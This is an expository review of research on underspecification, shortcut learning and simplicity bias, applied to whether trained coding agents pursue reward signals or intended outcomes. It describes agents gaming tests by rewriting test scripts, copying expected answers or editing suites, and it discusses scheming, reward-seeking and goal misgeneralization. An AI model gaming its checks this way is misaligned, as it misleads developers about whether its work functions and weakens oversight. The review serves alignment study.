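# Underspecification and shortcut learning: what they predict about whether a trained system pursues its reward signal or the intended outcome

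## How two different goals can fit the same training record

Machine learning adjusts a system until it scores well on a set of examples or tasks. Many different rules can earn the same score, so a good score does not show which one the system has learned. The difference may appear only later, in situations that training did not contain. Researchers have studied this problem mostly in classifiers, programs that sort images, texts or medical records into categories. A training process is underspecified if it could return many solutions with equally good scores. Trained systems often rely on rules that work on the training data but fail when the situation changes, which researchers call shortcut learning. Neural networks also tend to learn simple rules where complicated ones would fit as well, which is known as simplicity bias.

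The problem takes another form when the system acts and learns a goal. Designers usually want an outcome, such as a program that works or a customer whose complaint is resolved. They can seldom train on the outcome itself, so they train on a reward, a number that should track it. One trained system may pursue the outcome and another the reward, and their training records won't distinguish them as long as outcome and reward coincide. Does the research on classifiers predict which system training will produce?

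### Learning from labels and learning from reward

In supervised learning the training data are inputs with the right answers attached, the labels: a photograph and the word "cow", a scan and the diagnosis. A neural network is a formula with a very large number of adjustable weights, and training shifts the weights so that the formula's answers move closer to the labels. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, write this as a search for a rule $f$ with a low expected error on the training distribution $P$, the mix of situations from which the examples come:

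$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(X),Y)]$$

Here $X$ is an input, $Y$ its label and $\ell$ a penalty for the gap between the rule's answer and the label. A large network can memorise its examples, so engineers hold out a random part of the data and score the network on that part. This score, called the held-out performance, indicates roughly how well the rule will do on further data from $P$, but not on data from anywhere else.

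Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, the moons were always at the top left or bottom right, and the moons were smaller. A feature is any property of the input that a rule can use. Here, a rule based on shape, the number of white pixels or location would pass the held-out test, because the held-out pictures had the same regularities. The researchers then created a distribution shift, a difference between the situations in training and those that come later, by putting the stars and moons in new places. The network did no better than random guessing on these pictures, because it had learned to use location.

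Nothing in the pictures marked shape as the right answer. When several solutions fit the data equally well, the learner's inductive bias determines which one it learns. Inductive bias is anything that favors one of these solutions over another, such as the network's layout, its starting weights or the training algorithm. Geirhos and colleagues used a network in which every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next. They note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere in the picture, could not have learned the location rule, so it would have learned a different rule from the same pictures. A stress test is an evaluation, like theirs with the moved stars, designed to distinguish between solutions that perform equally well on ordinary held-out data.

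Reinforcement learning has no labels. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) describes it as a weaker form of supervised learning, in which the learner gets a single number, the reward, in place of an explicit target. The learner, or agent, acts in an environment, and its policy $\pi(y \mid x)$ gives the probability of each action $y$ in each state $x$. In policy-gradient methods, a widely used family, the agent attempts a task, a reward $r$ comes back, and the algorithm changes the weights $\theta$ roughly as follows:

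$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; r\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

The update shifts the weights in the direction that makes the chosen action more probable in that state, and it shifts them further when the reward is larger. Practical versions subtract an average from $r$, so that a poor result makes the action less probable. The designers' purpose is not in the formula and influences the update only through its effect on $r$.

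Carlsmith (2023) points out in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might feign good behaviour during training, that reinforcement learning makes rewarded actions more likely but leaves open which internal objectives, if any, this creates. Textbooks tend to pass over this question. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) states that the reward signal "defines the goal of the agent", and the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the agent's goal as choosing a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards. These statements correctly describe the problem the engineer has posed, but the claim that they also describe what the finished network pursues needs its own evidence.

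A claim that a policy "aims at" something should also be read modestly. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, define a seeker of X as something that favours the actions it believes will lead to X. They offer this definition as a way to predict behaviour and do not claim that the network contains a component corresponding to a motive.

### A coding agent and its test suite

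A coding agent is a language model that reads a task, writes and edits files, and runs programs. Its developers can reward it using a test suite, a set of small checks that run the agent's code and compare the results with the expected ones. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a minimal example, a short function that checks only whether the tests pass. It puts the agent's code and the tests in a temporary folder, runs the tests with a limit of three seconds, and returns 1 if they pass and 0 if they do not.

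The developers want software that works, and they use a test suite to check for it. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, which presents a benchmark of repairs to real software, treats passing tests as equivalent to a working repair, stating that if the tests that used to fail now pass, "this means the edit solves the issue". Suppose two policies are equally skilled, but one is outcome-directed and aims at working software, while the other is signal-directed and aims at a passing suite.

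| Situation | Policy that aims at working software | Policy that aims at a passing suite |
|---|---|---|
| The program works and the tests pass | Submits the program; reward 1 | Submits the program; reward 1 |
| The program works and the tests fail | Keeps the program and reports the faulty test; reward 0 | Changes the program until the tests pass, even if that breaks it; reward 1 |
| The program is broken and the tests pass | Goes on repairing; reward 1 if the repaired program passes too | Submits the program as it stands; reward 1 |
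| The agent can edit the tests | Leaves them alone or corrects a wrong one; reward depends on the program | Rewrites them where that is easier than writing the program; reward 1 if the edited suite counts |

All of these situations are plausible. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) found that at least 59.4% of the problems it audited had tests that reject functionally correct solutions. The audit covered problems that models often failed, so the share in the whole benchmark is probably lower. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, also from OpenAI, estimated that about 30% of the tasks in a successor benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, were broken. According to the news site NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*, some tests were so strict that they rejected correct code, and others were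 so thin that they accepted incomplete fixes. Both benchmarks are for measuring models, and a developer's private training tasks may have better or worse tests.

*EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for catching agents that cheat, lets the agent edit the tests. The agent works in a folder that holds the problem, a solution template, a file of test cases and the script that runs them, and it may change any of these files. It can rewrite the script so that everything passes, or submit a program that looks up the expected answers in the file of test cases. The researchers hold back a random 30% of the original cases, up to a maximum of ten, and do not tell the agent about them.

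Tests can be wrong in different ways, which affect the reward differently. When a test rejects working code, the outcome-directed policy loses reward. When a test is too thin to catch a bug, that policy loses nothing as long as it can finish the repair, because the repaired program also passes. Thin tests give the signal-directed policy extra reward only on tasks that the agent cannot solve properly, where a program that merely recites the expected answers earns 1 and an honest failure earns 0. A test suite can therefore be wrong quite often without making training favour either policy much.

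### Exact ties and near ties

Suppose first that, in training, every program that passes the test suite works, every working program passes, and the agent cannot tamper with the tests. The two policies then tie exactly, earning the same reward on every episode (one attempt at a task), and more training of the same kind adds nothing to tell them apart. Something other than reward must determine which policy the agent learns. Training can drift towards one of them even when their rewards are equal, because the weight change in the formula above depends on the current weights as well as on $r$.

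The two goals nearly tie when the test suite misjudges the software in a few episodes and the reward follows the suite. If a suite rejects working code in 10 tasks out of 1,000 and judges the other 990 correctly, an outcome-directed policy that solves every task gets 990 points, and an equally able signal-directed policy gets 1,000. The 1% gap always favors the signal-directed policy. Mallen and Shlegeris discuss a similar case, in which a coding agent's reward is the number of test cases passed plus a score from a second model. They observe that an agent that wants to pass only the correct tests gets less than the maximum reward, since it would get more by passing the erroneous tests too.

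A gap of this kind may not settle which goal the agent has learned. Reward can only strengthen actions that the agent has tried, and Mallen and Shlegeris think that many current models probably finish training without some of the cheats that would have been rewarded, because they never discovered them. An agent could also gain the missing 10 points through a narrow habit, such as changing the code to satisfy a test that demands something odd, and still aim at working software everywhere else. The reward favours certain behaviour on ten tasks, and inferring a general aim from that takes a further argument.

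D'Amour and colleagues draw a similar distinction for classifiers, between underspecification and what they call structural failure, where the unwanted feature improves the held-out score. Their example is a skin lesion classifier that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks carried information from the doctors' judgement that the image itself might lack, so the best-scoring classifier had to use them. They add that two identically trained predictors should share the same defects under structural failure but can differ under underspecification. For agents, this would mean that if a near tie favours the suite strongly enough, repeated runs all lean towards it. An exact tie allows the runs to differ, though a strong inductive bias could still make them all favour the suite.

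Exact ties are easier to reason about, and much of the theory assumes them. Given what OpenAI's audits found in tests that people had checked and published, near ties seem to be the usual case when training on test suites.

### What training can leave behind

Training might produce a policy that pursues the reward signal, one that pursues the intended outcome, or something else. The third possibility is overlooked when the question is treated as a choice between the first two. Carlsmith gives the example of an agent that earns reward for collecting gold coins. He calls an agent that comes to want gold coins a "training saint". Another agent might come to want anything made of gold, because coins were the only gold objects around, and it would do just as well in training. If both agents were then placed where gold cupcakes are easier to reach than coins, with the reward unchanged, the second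 would go for the cupcakes and lose reward. "Gold things" is a proxy goal, a goal other than the intended one that earns about the same reward in training. A coding agent might likewise end up aiming for code that resembles the tidy examples it has read, or for a screen without error messages.

A system that fits the training record may also have no single goal. Mallen and Shlegeris describe "kludges", patchworks of motives and routines, each active in its own context, that together earn full reward. Such an agent might copy expected answers when it can see them and flatter the user in conversation, with no purpose common to both. Mallen and Shlegeris give a reason to doubt that very fragmented kludges last. On an unfamiliar task the agent has no tailored routine, and if it knows which actions would earn reward, training strengthens the more general motive behind them. But they also find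 it highly plausible that developers use so few kinds of reward that a handful of separate motives could cover them all.

Carlsmith expects that a real system could pursue a mix of the specified goal, the reward and something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests language models for reward-seeking, a form of signal-directedness, and treats it as a property of a model on a given range of inputs. For example, a model might rely on rules of thumb about pleasing users in chat but reason about its grader, the process that scores its work, when it writes code.

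A signal-directed policy could aim at the passing suite, the grader's verdict or the number in a log file. These normally move together, but policies that aim at different ones could act very differently once someone breaks the link between them. Carlsmith's examples of pursuing the signal include manipulating sensor readings, swaying the human evaluators and altering numbers in a database. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, offers a usable criterion: a reward optimiser reliably chooses reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. Carlsmith's report is mainly about schemers, which pursue reward to gain power later for some other end. Højmark and colleagues do not try to separate schemers from agents that want reward for its own sake, because under oversight both adapt their behaviour to what they believe the grader rewards.

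*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to Mallen and Shlegeris's essay, argues that these distinctions affect how a system behaves after training. An agent with a coherent drive for reward has reason to seek it in inventive ways as its opportunities grow, while one that cheats on tests out of a loose collection of trained habits is unlikely to try strategies far from those it has practised.

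### Four views and three disputes

The question is which of these results training tends to produce when designers reward a measurement but want what it measures, and how much research on classifiers helps predict this.

On one view, chance decides which goal a system learns. D'Amour and colleagues argue that a training process sensitive only to held-out performance picks arbitrarily among equally good solutions. For goals, this would mean that runs differing only in their random start could produce different ones. Another view, based on the work of Geirhos and colleagues, is that training produces whichever solution relies on the feature the network can most easily compute, whether that is the state of the software or the state of the test suite. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, expect the reward signal to become the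 goal, because an idealised agent that learns its goal from rewards may conclude that the sending of the reward was what mattered, and no observation can refute this. Turner expects the goal to be an outcome or something correlated with it, because reward strengthens the computations that led to the reward, and those mostly concern the task.

These views differ on three questions. The first is whether findings about the features that classifiers use also hold for the goals of agents that act. The second is whether grading errors and a wide variety of training tasks favour the reward signal when the two goals are nearly tied. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) makes this question more precise for supervised learning. In its theory, learners given more data switch from a simple feature to a complex one only when the gain in prediction outweighs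 the added complexity. The third is how to interpret experiments on language models such as those of Højmark and colleagues, who change a model's beliefs about its grader and observe whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

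## The view that chance decides which solution is learned

If several solutions earn the same score and training responds only to the score, something unrelated to the designers' purpose must determine which solution the system learns. D'Amour and colleagues argue that in classifiers this can be something as trivial as the random seed, the number that starts a program's random number generator. The seed sets the network's starting weights and the order of its training examples, and engineers usually pick it without much thought. If the seed can determine whether an image classifier works well on snowy images, it might also determine whether a coding agent aims to write working software or to pass the tests.

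### The set of near-optimal predictors

D'Amour and colleagues make underspecification precise by writing $\mathcal{F}$ for all the rules the model could represent and $\mathcal{F}^*$ for those whose error is close to the lowest possible. A pipeline is underspecified when it could return many members of $\mathcal{F}^*$. With $R_P$ as defined earlier, and $\varepsilon$ for a gap too small to matter in practice, one can write:

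$$\mathcal{F}^* = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : R_P(f) \le \min_{g \in \mathcal{F}} R_P(g) + \varepsilon \,\}$$

A large network can reach the same score with many different settings of its weights. This is a problem only if members of $\mathcal{F}^*$ behave differently on inputs from outside $P$. The set may well contain a predictor that does what the designers want, but a pipeline that checks only the held-out score has no basis for selecting it over the others.

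In a structural failure, as with the skin lesion classifier and its ink marks, the wanted predictor lies outside $\mathcal{F}^*$, so the designers have to change the data or the objective to get it. In an underspecified problem, the wanted predictor is already in $\mathcal{F}^*$, so they could have it without losing held-out performance. D'Amour and colleagues think that many successful applications are of this kind. In image recognition, for example, the relevant parts of the picture are often enough to identify the object, so the network doesn't need to use the background.

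Structural failure should give every retrained copy of a model the same defects, so the evidence for underspecification is the variation between copies, not a large average drop in accuracy.

A simple model of an epidemic has the same problem without any neural network. It has two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the average number of days $D$ for which a person stays infectious. In a population of $N$ people, of whom $S$ are still susceptible, the number of infected people $I$ changes at the rate

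$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\,\frac{I}{N}\,S - \frac{I}{D}$$

Early in an epidemic almost everyone is susceptible, so $S/N \approx 1$ and the equation reduces to

$$\frac{dI}{dt} \approx \left(\beta - \frac{1}{D}\right) I$$

Infections then grow exponentially, and the early case counts determine only the difference $\beta - 1/D$. Suppose it is 0.2 per day. A transmission rate of 0.3 with ten infectious days fits, because 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. A rate of 0.7 with two infectious days fits equally well, because 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. The two versions match as long as almost everyone is susceptible, but at the peak about 30% of the population is infected at once in the first, and under 5% in the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to simulated early data, the peaks of their forecasts differed by orders of magnitude. The starting value of $D$ in the fitting procedure determined which forecast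 they got. Epidemiologists get around this with outside knowledge, such as measurements of how long patients remain infectious.

D'Amour and colleagues give an example from medical genetics that uses real data. Many genetic variants are so closely correlated that a risk score can use any one of a cluster and predict equally well. They built 1,000 scores for eye pressure that differed in which variant they used from each cluster. The scores performed about equally on British participants in the UK Biobank, a large medical database, but their performance varied far more on participants classed as non-British. A score's rank in the British group only weakly predicted its rank in the other group (the rank correlation was 0.135, where 1 would be perfect agreement).

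### Retraining with one small change

Nobody can use this kind of algebra to work out $\mathcal{F}^*$ for a deep network, so D'Amour and colleagues sampled from $\mathcal{F}^*$ instead. They trained the same model several times, changing only the random seed or a similarly minor choice, and confirmed that the copies had nearly equal held-out scores. Then they ran stress tests on all the copies. Some tests split the data into subgroups, such as patients with different skin types, some replaced the data with a shifted version, and some changed a single detail of an input and compared the model's two answers.

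They required more than a wide spread on the stress test. They also checked that the copies differed by more than sampling noise would produce, and they checked whether the held-out score predicted the stress score, because if it did, the copies were not really equivalent. They describe the procedure as conservative, since a handful of retrained copies covers only a small part of $\mathcal{F}^*$.

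| Model and number of runs | Held-out result | Stress test result |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 image classifier, 50 runs | 75.9% accuracy, standard deviation 0.1 points | 19.7% on heavily pixelated images, standard deviation 2.4 points |
| BiT image classifier, 30 runs | 86.2% accuracy, standard deviation 0.1 points | 46.2% on images with altered contrast, standard deviation 1.9 points |
| BERT rating the similarity of sentences, 100 runs | Correlation with human ratings from 0.87 to 0.90 | Correlation with the share of women in each job from 0.3 to 0.7 |
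| BERT resolving pronouns, 100 runs | 96.0% to 96.5% accuracy | Correlation with the share of women in each job from 0.26 to 0.51 |

ResNet-50 is a standard baseline, while BiT is a much larger network pretrained on 300 million images. All 30 BiT runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in fine-tuning, the last stage of training, so neither the extra scale nor the shared starting point removed the spread. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings, two ResNet-50 copies gave different answers on 51% of the pictures on average, compared with 25% on ordinary pictures of the same kinds of object.

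BERT is a Google language model that learns general patterns from a large body of text and is then fine-tuned on a particular task. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained it five times with different random seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times. Their stress tests measured how much each copy relied on a stereotype linking gender and occupation. For example, a copy that relied on it would rate "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking". Some copies relied on the stereotype much more than others, and the more accurate copies were hardly more likely to do so. In the pronoun task, copies that shared a pretraining seed also tended to rely on it to a similar degree, so the choice of seed had affected the outcome before fine-tuning began.

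The medical results are similar but less certain. The performance of ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test, and the smaller sample of those images is unlikely to explain the difference alone (p = 0.007). Two of the copies estimated risk almost identically on the familiar cameras but quite differently on the new one. Ten copies of a skin condition classifier also varied in accuracy within some skin types. The variation seemed systematic for one type (p = 0.03) but was consistent with sampling noise for another (p = 0.29). D'Amour and colleagues call the skin results exploratory.

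### A hundred copies of one language model

In the best-known experiment of this kind, a year earlier, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*) fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of a small final layer and the order of the training examples. On held-out data they scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of copies gave the same answer to an average of 93.1% of the questions.

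The researchers then used a stress test, HANS, which targets rules of thumb that work on the training data. One such rule is that a sentence follows from another if it reuses the same words. The rule fails on "The doctor visited the lawyer", which does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. On swapped sentences like these, the worst copy got 0% right and the best got 66.2%. In another category, where a phrase such as "behind the manager" separates subject and verb, the range was 4% to 76%. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can reach many solutions that score equally well, and that small accidents decide which one it reaches. They expected more variation if pretraining were also repeated, and D'Amour and colleagues later found that the pretraining seed did affect HANS scores.

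Later work suggests that the wide range among the copies reflects something closer to different rules than to one rule learned to different degrees. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a finding by Juneja and colleagues about the same 100 copies. One group did fairly well on the word-overlap questions and used sentence structure, while the other treated a sentence roughly as a bag of words. These groups almost exactly matched two separate basins, which are regions of good weight settings with a ridge of worse settings between them. In the research on classifiers, this is the closest example of two goals that fit the same record, with different training runs learning different ones.

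### High and low path dependence

The seed is only one of the training details that could affect which solution is learned. Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, define path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. Under maximum path dependence, the outcome depends strongly on what the network learns early, which varies from run to run. Early structures also survive to the end, so an engineer could inspect a half-trained model and predict the finished one. Under minimum path dependence, runs produce similar models regardless of the order in which they learn things. Late training often destroys and replaces early structures, so another finished run is a much better guide to the finished model than a half-trained version of it. Hebbar and Hubinger remain mostly agnostic about which case is closer to reality, and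 they list as an open question whether a model's "goal" varies between runs.

Hubinger (2022), in his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, gives evidence for both. For high path dependence, he cites the BERT experiment, reinforcement learning set-ups in which the agent sometimes learns a task and sometimes learns almost nothing, and a paper arguing that researchers can manufacture statistical significance by repeating a run until one comes out well. Only the BERT experiment directly concerns solutions with equal scores. An agent that never learned its task has a visibly worse training record, so its developers would discard it.

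Hubinger cites grokking as evidence for low path dependence. In grokking, a network trained on arithmetic appears to learn nothing general for a long time and then converges on the exact algorithm. He also cites Mingard and colleagues, who found that the probability of training arriving at a particular solution is similar to the probability of getting that solution by drawing weights at random and keeping only draws that fit the data. This suggests that the route through training matters little. Hubinger leans slightly towards low path dependence but considers high path dependence quite plausible too.

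Under either finding, chance can still affect which goal a system learns. The arithmetic task has only one exactly correct algorithm, whereas two aims both fit the agent's situation. The result of Mingard and colleagues makes training resemble a random draw in which some solutions are much more likely than others. If one solution has nearly all the probability, almost every run returns it. If two have similar probabilities, runs will differ even though the path of training doesn't affect the odds.

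Whether a deliberate change to training alters the learned solution is a separate question from whether chance does. A comment under Hebbar and Hubinger's post describes a small network trained on toy data, first with a penalty on large weights for about 100 steps and then without it. After 5,000 further steps, its decision boundary still differed from that of a network that had never had the penalty. The commenter argues that almost all random starts might lead to the same solution while a simple intervention leads to a different one. Another commenter replied that this should not count as path dependence, since the path would hardly matter in ordinary training. The result is encouraging for developers who want to steer a model, but it has no bearing on whether two runs without such an intervention will agree.

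Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how training history affects agents that learn to reach coloured shapes in mazes. They trained many agents in two stages, with a different target in each, and then made them choose between pairs of objects. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, and swapping the order of the stages could significantly change what the final agent pursued. A simple model that takes only the sequence of training stages as input predicted the choices well. Their main comparison covers 108 sequences with one agent for each, so the model could hardly have predicted these preferences if the random seed had decided them. In these mazes, chance apparently affected the agents' preferences much less than training history did.

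### Repeated runs of larger language models

Experiments on BERT are several years old, and current language models are far larger. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that comparisons across several seeds are rare because repeating the training of these larger models is expensive. The available studies measure different things, and few apply a proper stress test to models with equal held-out scores.

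The evidence mostly suggests that models pretrained with different random seeds end up similar. *PolyPythias* (2025) adds 45 pretraining runs to an existing family of models, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes. It reports highly consistent training dynamics across seeds, with some outlier runs. The models are small, with at most 410 million weights. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much models trained with different seeds disagree about the next word. The models first became alike, then diverged sharply, then slowly converged again. Larger models converged again faster, and the smaller ones never did. If this trend continues, seeds should matter less at today's scale, at least for predicting ordinary text. That wouldn't show that they matter less in unfamiliar situations, because the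 BERT copies also agreed on ordinary text.

Fine-tuning has given more varied results. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), the researchers fine-tuned each combination of model and dataset five times and measured how often the result complied with harmful requests. Every combination became more harmful than the original model, and the seed affected only how much. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model, the harmfulness score could be 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed.

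*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes another fine-tuning experiment, on a model with 35 billion weights, in which some properties varied between seeds and others barely did. Accuracy varied more between seeds than between any of the datasets or training recipes compared. Establishing even the largest effect, 6.3 percentage points, would have taken about 11 seeds per condition. But all three seeds produced models that reasoned entirely in Greek, as intended, and at nearly the same length, because the training target constrained these properties more tightly than accuracy.

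The experiment closest to the agent's case, *Why2Speak* (2026), uses reinforcement learning to compare a reward for accuracy with a reward for faithful reasoning. It runs each reward with three seeds and scores every run on a measure called the dependence gap. The accuracy reward gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, each statistically significant on its own, so the sign of the effect depended on the seed. The faithfulness reward gave +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. *Why2Speak* concludes that a finding from a single run may reflect noise in training rather than an effect of the reward. Three seeds are few, but they are enough to show that a significant result from one run can have the wrong sign.

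Research on emergent misalignment, in which models fine-tuned on something narrow such as insecure code start to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, gives mixed evidence. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to produce different outcomes by fine-tuning a model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice and varying how the size of the weight updates changed during training. They found no meaningful example of a run that learned the financial data at least as well as another but behaved better elsewhere, and the apparent differences shrank as they asked the models more questions. Small stress tests can therefore make equivalent models look different. Zhang and colleagues add that the runs might still have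 reached different solutions that all lead to misaligned behaviour.

### Two runs, two goals

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) extends underspecification to agents. It defines a training environment as ambiguous between two goals if both goals have the same set of optimal policies in every situation that training covers, which is the exact tie described earlier. The paper proves that training in such an environment may produce an agent that competently pursues the unintended goal in new situations, a failure known as goal misgeneralization.

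On the view that chance decides which solution is learned, repeating the same training can produce a different solution. Suppose a developer trains a coding agent twice, with different random seeds, on tests that pass exactly when the software works. One run could produce an agent that pursues working software and the other an agent that pursues its reward signal, even though both received the same reward throughout and their logs looked the same.

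How much one agent's result tells us about the next then depends on how runs vary. Suppose careful stress tests have established that the first agent is outcome-directed. Someone who was sure that all runs turn out alike, but did not know which way, can now be certain about the second agent. Someone who thinks every run has the same unknown chance of being outcome-directed, and considers all values of that chance equally likely, should raise their probability that the second agent is outcome-directed only from 1/2 to 2/3. After ten outcome-directed agents in a row, there is still a 1/12 chance that the eleventh is signal-directed. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a classifier's stress test results describe that particular trained model and reveal little about the method that produced it. A developer who retrains an agent for a new version would have to test it again.

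Variation would also let developers train several agents and keep one that passes their tests, but passing one test may say little about how an agent would do on others. Among the 100 BERT copies that D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, results on different stress tests were typically only weakly correlated, so a copy that resisted one shortcut was not much more likely to resist the others. Likewise, an agent that reports a faulty test when it sees one may still exploit a weak grader elsewhere.

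### Preferences that all runs share

One objection to this view is that neural networks share strong biases towards some solutions, for example those that use features that are easy to compute. Variation on one test also does not show that chance decides which of two goals is learned. Hubinger himself gives the example of a network that could sort objects by colour or by shape and always learns colour.

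The experiments on seeds support this objection better than their headlines suggest. In the study by McCoy and colleagues, performance was reasonably consistent on five of the six main HANS categories. All 100 copies scored between 0% and 4% on questions that pair a passive sentence with an active one that reverses the roles, such as "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers", so all of them used the word-overlap shortcut there. Even in the most variable category, the average score was 28%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The copies differed in how far they relied on a shortcut that nearly all of them had learned. For images, the shared failure was even larger relative to the differences between copies. The 50 ResNet-50 copies of D'Amour and colleagues fell from 75.9% on the standard test to 25.9% on ObjectNet, which has fewer kinds of object.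 That drop was about 250 times the standard deviation between copies, which was 0.2 points.

A defender of the chance view can fairly reply that they never claimed all solutions were equally likely. D'Amour and colleagues say the pipeline's choice is arbitrary with respect to the held-out score, but the pipeline could still make the same choice every time. Their evidence shows that changing the seed alone sometimes produces large differences in behaviour, but not how often the seed decides between two distinct solutions. None of the seed studies above scored runs on whether the trained system pursued its reward signal or the intended outcome.

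An earlier experiment suggests that whether chance decides the solution depends on the system. McCoy and colleagues describe a study in which some of the same researchers trained 100 copies of each of six types of network on artificial data that fitted two generalisations equally well. In some types, every copy preferred the same generalisation. In others, some copies strongly preferred one and some the other. The types differed only in design, so a strong enough bias in the design eliminated chance. For a coding agent with such a bias, one training run would be a good guide to the next, even if the bias favoured passing the test suite and every copy learned the same wrong goal.

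## The view that the most easily computed feature is learned

When copies of a network trained with different random seeds all learn the same solution, something other than the seed must determine which solution they learn. Several groups of researchers think networks learn the solution that relies on the feature they can compute most easily. If so, a developer could in principle predict a coding agent's goal by finding out whether "the software works" or "the test suite passes" is easier for that network to compute.

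### Four classes of rules

Geirhos and colleagues sort the rules a network could learn into four classes, each contained in the one before. The widest holds every possible rule, including useless ones. In their task of telling stars from moons, one useless rule is to answer "star" whenever there is a white pixel, since moons have white pixels too. The second class holds the rules that fit the training pictures, some of which only memorise them. The third holds those that also pass the held-out test, and the narrowest holds the intended solution, which keeps working when the situation changes. Shortcuts, such as the location rule their network learned, pass the held-out test but lie outside the narrowest class.

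*When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) describes classifiers for fake news and sarcasm that relied on text length. The held-out score could not reveal this shortcut, because length was also correlated with the label in the held-out data.

Geirhos and colleagues attribute shortcuts partly to the fact that a classifier can tell categories apart without learning what a member of each category looks like. Standard networks label a cat with the skin texture of an elephant as "elephant", because texture was enough to separate the animals in training. Another network seemed to detect pneumonia in X-ray scans but had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and relied on pneumonia being more common in some hospitals than others. Geirhos and colleagues add that very large datasets still contain many opportunities for shortcuts.

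This account explains why shortcuts exist. It doesn't predict which of the many rules that pass the held-out test a network will learn, and calling the learned rule "easy" afterwards doesn't explain why the network learned it. The view needs a measure of ease that researchers can apply before they see which feature the network uses.

### One simple feature against 249 complex ones

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built artificial data with features of known complexity. Each input is a list of numbers, 50 by default, and each number is one feature. A linear feature is positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single threshold separates them. A slab feature has several bands of values that alternate between the two classes. The researchers define a feature's complexity as the fewest linear pieces a rule needs to separate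 the classes perfectly using only that feature, which is one for the linear feature and four for a slab feature with five bands.

In the basic dataset, one feature was linear and the others were slabs, and each predicted the label perfectly on its own. A network could have used any of them, but using all of them would have been safest, since small disturbances to a few features would then rarely change its answer.

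To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers scrambled only the simple feature, replacing it in each test input with that of another, randomly drawn example so that it carried no information about the label. In a separate test, they scrambled all the complex features instead. They scored how well the network ranked examples of one class above the other, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. Scrambling the simple feature reduced the score to 0.5. Scrambling all the complex features left it at 1.0 and did not change the network's confidence in its answers. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks.

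The result was the same with 249 complex features and one simple one, in networks with 2,000 hidden units. When the researchers removed the simple feature and trained again on the same number of examples, the networks learned the complex features and reached 100% accuracy. So the networks had enough data and capacity to learn the complex features, but did not learn them when the simple one was present.

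In another dataset, the simple feature was uninformative for 10% of the examples, so a rule that used it alone could be right only 95% of the time, while the seven-band slab features predicted the label every time. The networks still relied on the simple feature alone and scored about 95% on test data. A search over learning rates and other training settings did not change this. Accuracy on the training data was above 98%, so the networks had presumably memorised many of the uninformative examples without learning a slab feature that would have classified them all correctly.

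Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in images that placed a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle, with a zero always above a car and a one always above a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one reached 95.4% accuracy when it had only the vehicle to learn from. Averaging several networks did not help because each had learned the same simple feature.

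They also proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer and one particular dataset. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, extended it to a wider family of datasets, in which the features vary independently within each class. They showed that if a straight boundary on one feature separates the classes, training leads to a network that depends on that feature alone, even when other features would also separate them. This holds in the limit of a very wide network and under some technical conditions. They also found that networks trained on real photographs depended on only a small part of the information in their inputs.

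### Features that an untrained network already represents

Counting linear pieces works for synthetic data, but nobody knows how many pieces it takes to tell colour from texture in a photograph. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) used a measure that also applies to images. They passed images through a network with random starting weights. They then trained a linear decoder to identify the shape, texture or colour of the object in each image from the activity in the network's upper layers. High decoding accuracy means that the untrained network already represents the feature in a form that later layers can easily use.

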